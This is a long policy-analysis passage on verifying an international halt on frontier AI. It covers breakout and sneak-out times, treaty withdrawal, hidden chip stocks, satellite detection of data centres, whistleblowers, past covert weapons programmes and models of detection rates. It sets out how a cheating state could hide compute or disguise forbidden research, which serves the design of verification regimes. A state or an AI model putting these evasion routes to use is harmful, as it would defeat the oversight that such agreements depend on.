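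New data centres would come too late to matter much in the first few months. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned site of a gigawatt or more will take twelve. A gigawatt would power about a million H100s, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000. The state would also need chips for any new data centre.

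On these assumptions, a state with a million declared chips might have a new frontier model one to three months after deciding to break out. No one knows how long it would then need to reach superintelligence.

The honest state would detect a breakout almost immediately, because locking inspectors out of a data centre is convincing evidence of cheating. If both sides had been level and the honest state restarted its own programme three months later, at the same speed, it would be three months behind. That is less than the seven and a half months it lost in the earlier example of a hidden project at half speed. But breakout would do more harm than the hidden project if three months at full speed were enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

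Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared chips the easier part of the problem, because an operator can always cut the power to a whole site. But in an open breakout, the operator answers to the state that is breaking out. Their paper leaves aside how one country would check another's enforcement. The MIRI draft would gather chips into a limited number of known sites, partly so that other states could disable them.

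### Chips built during a slowdown

If an agreement pauses AI research but lets chip factories keep producing, a later race will start with far more computing power than the earlier one had.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, accepts this risk. It recommends that the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030, just short of an intelligence explosion, while computing power continues to grow. More computing power would let researchers use large models whose written reasoning people can read. It would also keep legal projects ahead of hidden ones, because a hidden project could use ideas leaked from the legal projects but not their chips.

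In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" and calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

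These figures are very uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, estimates the factor for each tenfold change at 6, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. With a hundredfold increase, a year would shrink to between six days and a month. For 2040, the range is a few hours to two and a half days, if the relationship still holds so far beyond anything observed. But even a month, the slow end of the range for 2033, leaves governments little time to argue about a violation.

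Forbidden algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden ones at once.

Plan A proposes destroying the extra chips if the deal fails. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim is to return the world to roughly where it started by destroying the data centres built after the deal. The plan puts American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's reach. Chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side.

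Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the cheater could have copied its new models to safety. It might also have prepared to defend its data centres. He worries most that the honest state would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear states from striking first, and here it would discourage the honest state from punishing the cheater, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return.

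China would have a particular reason to hesitate. By 2040 in the scenario, it has 20 percent of the world's active computing and America has 35 percent. If both sides destroyed everything except their reserves, China would have a tenth of America's computing instead of more than half. To prevent quick rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then make up most of the physical economy. Davidson's objection seems strong to me only if leaders have stopped believing that the explosion would endanger them too, but they might well have by then.

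He would rather freeze the hardware and let software advance slowly. The AI Futures Project agrees that limiting computing might be easier to enforce. But improved software can leak to a hidden project, and the smaller models might be harder to understand. The MIRI draft takes a middle course on hardware by letting monitored factories keep making chips but banning research into better ones.

How much the accumulated chips matter depends on how likely the agreement is to fail and what would happen without one. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Davidson says that someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone loses little if a later race goes faster. For someone who expected slow progress and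 a 10 percent risk without an agreement, the chips could make things much worse.

### Leaving by the rules

A state can also leave an agreement lawfully. Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw, after giving notice, if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require three months' notice, the original START treaty six, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons twelve. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

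Under the MIRI draft, withdrawal takes twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other parties may still act against it afterwards if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that negotiators could add stronger barriers, such as mutual kill switches or chips that need several countries' approval to keep running.

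Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for leaving the agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The signatories would need to leave in time to stay ahead, so he bases the notice period on the fastest construction time.

A long notice period protects the states that stay in an agreement but hurts a state with good reason to leave, such as one that has been cheated. In the earlier example, the cheated state discovers a half-speed covert project after twelve months. If it waited out four months' notice before restarting, it would be eight months behind. With twelve months' notice it would be a full year behind, and under the MIRI terms it would no longer have the chips to restart. In practice it would be unlikely to wait, since treaty law lets states suspend an agreement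 after a serious breach by another party, and the MIRI draft allows direct action against the violator. Negotiators would still be wise to specify what a cheated state may do with its own chips.

### Sneak-out with hidden chips

The breakout formula also applies to a secret project, but outsiders no longer know N. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were under audit. If China had a million chips, up to 15,000 could still be unaudited. Small sites are much easier to hide than large ones.

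Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors can track every new chip from the factory, they only have to find the chips a state hid before the agreement began. The hidden stock then cannot grow, though each improvement in methods makes it more useful.

A secret project could also start from an existing AI model and build on the training already done, just as most of the enrichment work had already been done on Iran's 60 percent uranium. By Scher and colleagues' count, there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. This is why the draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. A thousand hidden H100s could reach that limit in three days.

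Inspectors would also get less warning than they do with uranium. When a state moves enriched uranium to a secret plant, some is missing from the declared stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

### Forbidden research inside permitted work

Secret research matters more in AI breakout than in nuclear breakout. Better AI methods reduce F itself, which shortens both an open breakout and a hidden one, whereas a better bomb design does little to reduce the uranium a state needs. If a covert team kept up the historical rate of improvement for a year, the 29-day run at the start of this section would take about ten days.

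A laboratory would have many ways to hide prohibited research in permitted work. Under the MIRI draft, developers must hand over the code and data for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors check that these runs use only approved techniques. Smaller runs, such as a week on sixteen H100s, need no approval and are enough for many experiments. The draft also allows exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. A laboratory could test a general method in one of these fields and describe it as a narrower one.

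Auditors could look for research disguised as other work. Dean and Larsen want companies to log what every chip is doing, and they think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company limited to 20 percent for capabilities research might be using 26 percent. The auditors would also have to agree on what counts as capabilities research, since making a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

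Secret research into better AI methods resembles the slow diversion of uranium that the IAEA looks for in a plant's accounts. Auditors can account for chip-hours in the same way, but not for ideas. The cheater would have trouble using what it found, because an unapproved method in a monitored run might give it away. It would have to save the method for hidden chips or an open breakout. The honest state could then face a project that moves much faster than its chip count would suggest.

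### Nuclear and AI breakout side by side

Kokotajlo points to another difference, which affects the motive for breaking out. A country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to destroy it by accident, but he thinks advanced AI built under present conditions would more likely than not turn on its makers.

| | Uranium for a bomb | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 | Unknown, and falling as methods improve |
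| Crossing the line | A chain reaction happens or it does not | Gradual gains that are hard to test |
| Equipment | Centrifuges | Chips, most of them already in ordinary use |
| Making more | Each bomb needs more uranium | Copies need only chips to run on |
| Head start | Enriched uranium, which inspectors can miss from a store | Existing models, which a state can copy unnoticed |
| Open breakout | A year under the 2015 deal, under a week by 2025 | Perhaps one to three months to a new frontier model |
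| Sneak-out | Needs hidden centrifuges and uranium | Needs hidden chips |
| Secret research | Helps with the weapon, saves little uranium | Reduces the computing needed on every route |

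## How long a secret AI project could stay hidden

A covert project needs chips, people who know how to use them, and a building that can power and cool them. Each of these can reveal the project, but a smaller project leaves fewer traces. How long it can stay hidden therefore depends heavily on how large it has to be.

### Following the chips

A search for hidden chips can start at the factory, because few factories can make advanced AI chips and their components. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI suggests that inspectors could install cameras and count components at each stage of production, including defective parts that the factory is supposed to destroy. China's growing chip industry complicates this,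 but it also relies on a few large plants.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. That could change if dangerous AI came to need fewer or simpler chips, but they expect such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

Chips already sold are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. However, it has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of them, partly because it has looked only for very large sites. Inspectors working under a treaty could demand invoices and shipping records that Epoch AI never sees, and would presumably do much better.

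Smuggling leaves gaps in the records of where AI chips go. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that large volumes of AI chips are probably being smuggled into China, and that existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data on the trade. According to a Reuters report described in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. A tracker can show where a suspect shipment went, but not how many other shipments were smuggled without raising suspicion.

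Buyers for secret nuclear programmes use front companies and forged documents, and they often succeed, but they leave records because they work within ordinary systems of trade and finance. *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and a partner organisation used machine learning to look for such records in public data. A hidden data centre would leave similar records, both for its chips and for its specialised electrical and cooling equipment.

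### What a data centre looks like from outside

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, and its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Satellites are good at following sites that analysts already know about. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit with long experience of studying nuclear sites from space, tests this on two large data centres. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, pictures from May 2024 show fenced construction yards five months before the company announced the project. In April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from that month shows unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, analysts counted the cooling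 units and estimated the site's power at 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

Epoch AI combines satellite pictures with permits and data on chip supplies. Its *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW. Nobody was trying to hide these sites, however. FAS considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and its methods are meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may sit in ordinary buildings with none of the usual features of a data centre.

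Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the outward signs fade as a site shrinks, assuming that nobody is hiding it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from above | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
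| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus many other businesses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

They conclude that inspectors could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from satellite images, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state tries to hide a site, nobody can rule out one of 10,000 or even 100,000, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Even a site of 10,000 could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about three days.

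Electricity records are of limited help in finding a secret project. A utility can see a 10 MW load that barely changes between noon and midnight, but many factories draw power the same way. The utility would also have to cooperate, and it would probably answer to the government under suspicion. The records are more useful for checking a building that has already attracted attention for another reason. So are noise and vibration sensors, because they have to be close to the building.

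### The study behind the 10-megawatt figure

The 10 MW figure rests partly on a small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed the only four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample therefore contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program's real size limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, because a program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. None of the large sites was disguised, so a perfect score on them does not show that the program would recognise a site that a cheating state was trying to hide.

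Searching a whole country also requires a very low rate of false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, and a country had a million buildings of roughly the right size, inspectors would have a thousand innocent sites to rule out.

The physical argument for the threshold is stronger than the test. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is worth investigating. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure relies on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

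Even if the limit stays at 10 MW, more computing will fit under it over time, because newer chips do more with each watt. The Omaha site uses about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent today. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or 0.44 kilowatts each. A 10 MW site holds about 8,400 H100-equivalents at today's ratio and would hold 23,000 at the 2028 ratio. An agreement that stopped the production of better chips would slow this growth.

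### People who know

For these reasons, some specialists would rely more on human sources than on satellite pictures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six main ways to check whether a state is complying. Three use technology to monitor chips whose location is known. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper classes satellite pictures as a supplement, because a determined state could get round them.

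A secret AI project would have many potential witnesses by default. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Suppose each of 287 people independently had a 0.4 percent chance of revealing the project in any given year. The chance that at least one would do so within the year is 1 − 0.996^287, or 68 percent, which is about 9 percent a month. For a team of 30, it would be 11 percent a year, or 1 percent a month. The 0.4 percent is invented, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing really is, since that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

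A well-prepared liar may also pass an interview. The AI Futures Project would like lie detectors for this purpose to be developed faster, provided that no single government or company controls them. Baker and colleagues left lie detectors off their list of research priorities because governments could easily abuse them.

Analysts can also track where experts go. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret bomb project, and wrote to Stalin to say so. But this sign would be much less useful under a halt, since everybody would have stopped publishing frontier research. Inspectors would instead have to check where well-known researchers now worked and what they did there.

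Intelligence agencies can investigate without the suspected state's permission, for example by stealing documents or recruiting an insider. But their evidence is often hard to use. A government may have to show its allies an intercepted message to persuade them, and could lose the source by doing so.

Automation will probably reduce the number of witnesses. If AI systems do most of the engineering, a project may need only managers, some maintenance staff and a few researchers. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require these AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Whoever removed that behaviour so the project could cheat would be another potential witness.

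### How many chips would escape

Estimates of the computing power that would escape monitoring differ by a factor of a hundred, partly because they answer different questions.

MIRI guesses that a serious verification effort would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, including chips hidden before the agreement began, but says that nobody knows. It expects the number to fall over time as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them, although it knows of no good estimate of how fast they wear out.

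The AI Futures Project estimated, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China began a year before a deal, and that both the diversion and the American effort to prevent it were competent. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the reasoning, most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, and most of the rest can be traced through chip companies' sales records. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 percent of chips are in large sites that states could declare.

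The earlier figure of 15,000 hidden chips was calculated by applying Astral Codex Ten's 1.5 percent to China's own stock, while the AI Futures Project's estimate is a share of the world's computing power. Of today's 20.2 million chips worldwide, 0.1 to 1.4 percent is between 20,000 and 280,000. The upper figure is a quarter of all the chips that Epoch AI attributes to China. The larger figures are safer to plan with.

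A third estimate comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who start from the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a particular company. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of these to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

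| Estimate | What it describes | H100-equivalents today | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A guess at what escapes a strong worldwide regime | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% |
| AI Futures Project | A well-run Chinese diversion | 20,000–280,000 | 0.1–1.4% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips that public data cannot account for | About 1 million | 5% |

The table treats each chip as one H100. The first two ranges are close, which is only weak evidence that they are right, because both come from people who favour an agreement and neither has been tested. The third is higher mainly because it relies on what outsiders can learn without inspections. Most of the chips it counts probably belong to businesses with no reason to hide them.

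All of these numbers will grow as the world's stock of AI chips grows. The median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the Chinese project, cited in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's work, comes from a scenario in which the world has around 200 million by 2029. The AI Futures Project adds that this figure does not account for detection.

If about 100,000 H100-equivalents is the most that could stay hidden in one place, hiding 500,000 would take at least five places, each with its own staff and power supply. If inspectors have a 2 percent chance of finding each place in a given month, they have nearly a 10 percent chance of finding at least one that month.

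### What past secret programmes suggest

No state has yet run a covert AI project under an agreement, so the closest evidence comes from secret weapons programmes. The time it took to detect them varied widely across five well-documented cases.

| Programme | Work began | Convincing evidence | Lag | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | 1–2 years | An exiled opposition group announced it |
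| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2–3 years | Western intelligence found it |
| Reactor at Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | Spring 2007 | 6 years | Israel obtained photographs from inside |
| Uranium enrichment, Iraq | 1982 | Mid-1991 | 9 years | Inspectors searched after the Gulf War |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A senior scientist defected |

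Several of these dates are open to argument. Iran told the IAEA that it began building Fordow in the second half of 2007, but satellite pictures show work there in 2006. American, British and French agencies knew about the site for some time before their leaders announced it, so the lag was shorter for those three governments. The Soviet programme began long before 1975, but the treaty banning biological weapons came into force that year.

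In two of the cases, outsiders saw evidence long before they understood it. American analysts noticed the Syrian building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was for until they saw the photographs from inside. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Western experts disagreed about whether to believe it. Ten years passed before Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the programme.

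The Soviet case also gives little reason to count on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked several hundred thousand person-years before one of them gave the West a convincing account. If each person had a one in 300,000 chance of exposing a project each year, a team of 300 would have a one in a thousand chance of exposure from within each year. The Soviet Union kept its scientists from travelling and punished leaks severely, and most staff knew only their own part of the work. Researchers elsewhere may well be more likely to talk, but the 0.4 percent in the earlier example could still be far too high.

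Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre during the 1980s to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, secret enrichment research went on in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors' mandate did not let them inspect. The MIRI draft would give inspectors much wider powers, which is one reason to expect shorter lags before a secret project is detected.

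The sample contains only programmes that somebody discovered, a bias that checking dates cannot remove. A state that successfully hid a programme and then quietly closed it would not appear in the table. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president disclosed this in 1993. Other governments had strongly suspected the programme, but the details might never have come out under a different president. True lags are therefore probably longer, on average, than those in the table.

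AI sites are easier to detect than these programmes in some ways and harder in others. Chips come from a handful of companies that keep records, data centres use a lot of power whenever they operate, and commercial satellites now photograph most of the world far more often than spy satellites did in the 1980s. But a data centre gives off no radioactive traces and looks the same as thousands of legal ones. Finding an enrichment plant is almost enough to prove a violation, because such plants have few innocent uses, but an inspector who finds an undeclared data centre may still have to prove what it was doing.

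Timing may be the most important difference between hidden nuclear sites and hidden AI projects. Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor were all discovered before they had produced any nuclear material, because building them took years. A covert AI project that starts with chips and a working building could be training models within weeks. A two-year delay in detection, which was short enough to catch Fordow before it produced anything, might be much too long for an AI project.

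### A monthly chance of detection

The simplest way to turn all this into a number is to assume that the other side has the same chance, p, of obtaining convincing evidence in every month. The chance that a project is still hidden after t months is then

S(t) = (1 − p)^t,

and the average detection lag is 1/p months.

| Monthly chance | Found within 1 year | Found within 3 years | Half found by | Average lag |
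|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 52% | 34 months | 50 months |
| 10% | 72% | 98% | 7 months | 10 months |

Some secret projects would stay hidden for much longer than the average. If the chance of detection is 10 percent a month, more than a quarter of projects are still hidden after a year. If it is 2 percent, nearly half are still hidden after three years, and one in ten after nine and a half.

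Using the midpoint of each range, the five past programmes stayed hidden for a total of about 400 months. Five discoveries in 400 months is a rate of a little over 1 percent a month. With so few cases, any rate from 0.4 to 2.5 percent would fit the data, and allowing for undiscovered programmes would lower the estimate. The rate for the three nuclear sites, excluding the two wider programmes, is about 2.5 percent.

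Under a strong agreement, 10 percent seems reasonable for a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents and several hundred staff, since it would leave traces in sales records, satellite pictures and people's careers. For a site with a small team and well under 10,000 H100-equivalents, 2 percent may be too high. Both figures are judgements informed by the evidence above, and nobody has measured either rate.

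The chance of detection is unlikely to stay constant. It is probably highest at the beginning, when chips go missing and new equipment arrives, and it may rise again if the project expands or its results become visible. Evidence can also build up, so a clue from the first year may make sense only in the third.

A government also has reason to worry differently as time passes. Suppose a covert project exists and is equally likely to be easy to detect, with a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, or hard to detect, with a 2 percent chance. If a year passes without a discovery, the probability that the project is hard to detect rises from 50 percent to nearly 75 percent. After three years, it is above 95 percent. But the lack of a discovery also makes it more likely that no project exists, and inspectors cannot easily tell these explanations apart.

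### Detecting forbidden research

Most of the methods above look for chips, so they would miss much of the research that a halt forbids. MIRI cites early work on recent advances in AI methods, which found that about two-thirds of the advances needed less computing speed than sixteen H100s provide. About two-thirds also used less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments, the level at which monitoring of training begins under the MIRI draft. Even perfect control of chips would therefore have prevented only about a third of these advances.

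Iran also kept its nuclear research hidden for longer than its buildings. The plant at Natanz became public within two years of the start of construction, but Iran later admitted that it had begun working on centrifuges in 1985, seventeen years before the plant was exposed.

Researchers have to test a new method on a large model before they can rely on it, which gives inspectors a chance to detect the work. Under the MIRI draft, an unapproved method in the code of a monitored training run is evidence of forbidden research. MIRI suggests that inspectors could extend this check to every use of monitored chips, however small. A team with hidden chips would escape the check, so detecting its research at this stage would depend on finding the chips.

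The other approach is to watch the researchers. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI believes a few hundred of them matter most. It guesses that if the top 500 stopped, progress in methods would fall to about a third of its current speed. If that is right, inspectors could learn a lot by checking that 500 named people were not working on AI research.

MIRI would also place auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research. OpenAI, for example, might sell products based on existing models while American and Chinese auditors checked that its engineers were not making new and more capable ones. As a precedent, the American government keeps two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Those inspectors know what a violation looks like, but MIRI admits that it does not yet have a workable definition of the research it wants to ban. Without one,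 an auditor could watch a violation and not recognise it.

Watching 500 people also works only while people do the research. MIRI assumed in its plan that AI systems were not yet driving progress, and warned that verification would become harder once they were. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. If that continues, a small team could direct work that once needed hundreds of experts, and inspectors would have fewer careers to follow. But these systems would need their own chips, and a project that used many chips would be easier to find than one person working in a notebook.

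## How far a secret project could get with hidden chips

The most detailed argument that an undetected project would progress slowly on hidden chips comes from *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

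Plan A lets AI development continue under supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten, both countries first move nearly all their chips into data centres that the other side can audit. They then set a limit on AI capability and raise it together, while companies keep training better models within it. In the mid-2030s the two governments hold the limit at about the level of the best human experts. They spend the next several years using systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

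In one branch of the scenario, a Chinese project cheats with about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the top of MIRI's range for what might escape a strong inspection regime. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research, so the legal researchers have 200 times as much computing power as the hidden project.

### Where the factor of six comes from

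The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold change in computing power changes the length of an intelligence explosion, also called takeoff, by a factor of about six. With a tenth of the chips, a hidden project's takeoff would therefore take about six times as long.

The model behind this estimate works as follows. Suppose a project has 1/k of the computing power and takes N times as long to get from one level of capability to the next. Its research on better methods then slows down for two reasons:

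- The project can run fewer experiments. If research effort varies with computing power raised to the power a, having 1/k of the chips slows the research by a factor of k^a.
- It also needs better methods to reach the same level. It trains at 1/k of the speed for N times as long, so its software has to be k/N times as efficient. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and this slows the research by a further factor of (k/N)^b.

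Multiplying the two gives N = k^a × (k/N)^b, and solving for N gives

N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b)).

If k is 10, illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 give a sixfold slowdown. If good ideas run out very quickly, b is large and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten, because better software can't make up for the missing chips. If ideas never get harder to find, b is zero and the secret project loses only the experiments it can't run. The AI Futures Project asked AI researchers how much experiments matter. Its remaining uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

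### Stretching the rule

Under the formula, each tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff 6 times slower. A hundredfold cut therefore makes it 6 × 6 = 36 times slower, and a 200-fold cut about 60 times slower. The 80 percent interval for the factor of 6 is 3.5 to 8, which gives a slowdown of 18 to 120 times for the 200-fold cut. The table applies the same formula to hidden projects of other sizes, comparing each with legal research that uses 100 million H100-equivalents.

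| Hidden H100-equivalents | Legal research has | Takeoff slower by | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 times as much | 220 times | 43–510 |
| 500,000 | 200 times as much | 60 times | 18–120 |
| 1.5 million | 67 times as much | 26 times | 10–44 |
| 3 million | 33 times as much | 15 times | 7–24 |

These figures are uncertain. The formula assumes that *a* stays the same however far computing power falls, which may not hold today even for a tenfold cut and could be badly wrong at a two-hundredth. Some methods show their benefits only in large models, so a project that cannot train a large model may not be able to tell which of its ideas are good. The formula also assumes that a project can always keep improving its existing model. If some advances require training a new model from scratch, the smaller project suffers more. Both problems would make it slower than the formula implies.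 Methods that leak from legal projects would make it faster, and the formula leaves them out.

The figure of 200 also compares the hidden project with all the legal research in the world. Many companies do that research, and they duplicate much of one another's work. The gap with a single leading company is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and service to customers. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be 2 to 3 million. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would have a twentieth to a thirtieth of that computing power, and the rule would make it 10 to 14 times slower. Counting only OpenAI's research would make the gap smaller still.

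### More than a decade, and less than one chance in ten

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state hiding 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to go through an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario's world, 1.5 percent is 3 million H100-equivalents, the last row of the table. With the fifteenfold slowdown in that row, a takeoff that would last one year at full speed would take fifteen years, but one that would last three months would take less than four years. The estimate of a decade therefore depends as much on how long an unhindered takeoff would last as on how many chips the cheater has.

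One reader took the scenario to mean that the project with 500,000 chips would match the best human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. In the branch where everyone races, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why the hidden project should need more than ten years to do about one year's work. The reply was that computing power drives progress and the project has very little. Under the simple rule, a year's work would take the project sixty years rather than fourteen. Leaked methods probably explain part of the difference.

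Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, quotes the scenario as putting the probability that the project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at "less than 10%". The risk of detection could account for most of that low estimate. If inspectors have a 2 percent chance of finding the project each month, it has a 9 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. At 1 percent a month, which is closer to the record of past secret weapons programmes, it has a 30 percent chance. For the estimate to hold at that rate, the project would have to be too slow in most of the cases where it stayed hidden. The AI Futures Project says that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

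According to the scenario, a covert project would not be worth attempting because it would be unlikely to succeed. The reader disagrees, arguing that China would gain by slowing America down even if the project failed. But that gain is a stronger reason to sign the agreement than to cheat on it, because China would get the slowdown just by signing and could lose it if a hidden project were discovered.

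### A frontier model in a month

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that a shortage of chips may hold a cheater back less than Plan A assumes. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the 2026 models fall within a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which includes reinforcement learning according to a clarification that backslashN cites, and many used considerably less.

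A hidden project could complete a run of that size quite easily. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 H100s would finish it in 29 days, and 500,000 in six. Even a site with 10,000, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would finish in under ten months.

BackslashN's worry applies especially to Plan A, because the plan lets everyone read about new methods on the assumption that only monitored data centres have the computing power to use them. If 100,000 chips are enough for a frontier model, some unmonitored sites may already have enough computing power.

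Plan A partly addresses this problem because its legal frontier advances mainly by adding chips. The 100 million H100-equivalents in the scenario could perform about 10^30 operations in a year, ten thousand times as many as the run in the example, while the hidden 500,000 could perform about 6 × 10^27. A cheater could still reproduce a 2026 model, but it would be far out of date by then.

Kaplan's figures are more worrying for an agreement that halts development at today's level, because the hidden project would only have to beat models it could reproduce in a month.

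### Why one training run is not enough

Reproducing a model takes much less compute than inventing a better one. Before a company commits to a large run, its researchers test many ideas on smaller models, and most of those ideas fail. They also use a growing amount of compute to run AI agents that do part of the research. The final training run uses only the compute that is left. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI systems, because outsiders can't see either.

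Suppose, for illustration, that the final run uses a tenth of the computing power that goes into a new generation of models. A generation with a final run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^27 FLOP in total. 100,000 chips could do the final run in about a month, but would need almost ten months for the whole generation. A cheater with a stolen recipe could skip most of the experiments until it caught up, and would then have to run its own.

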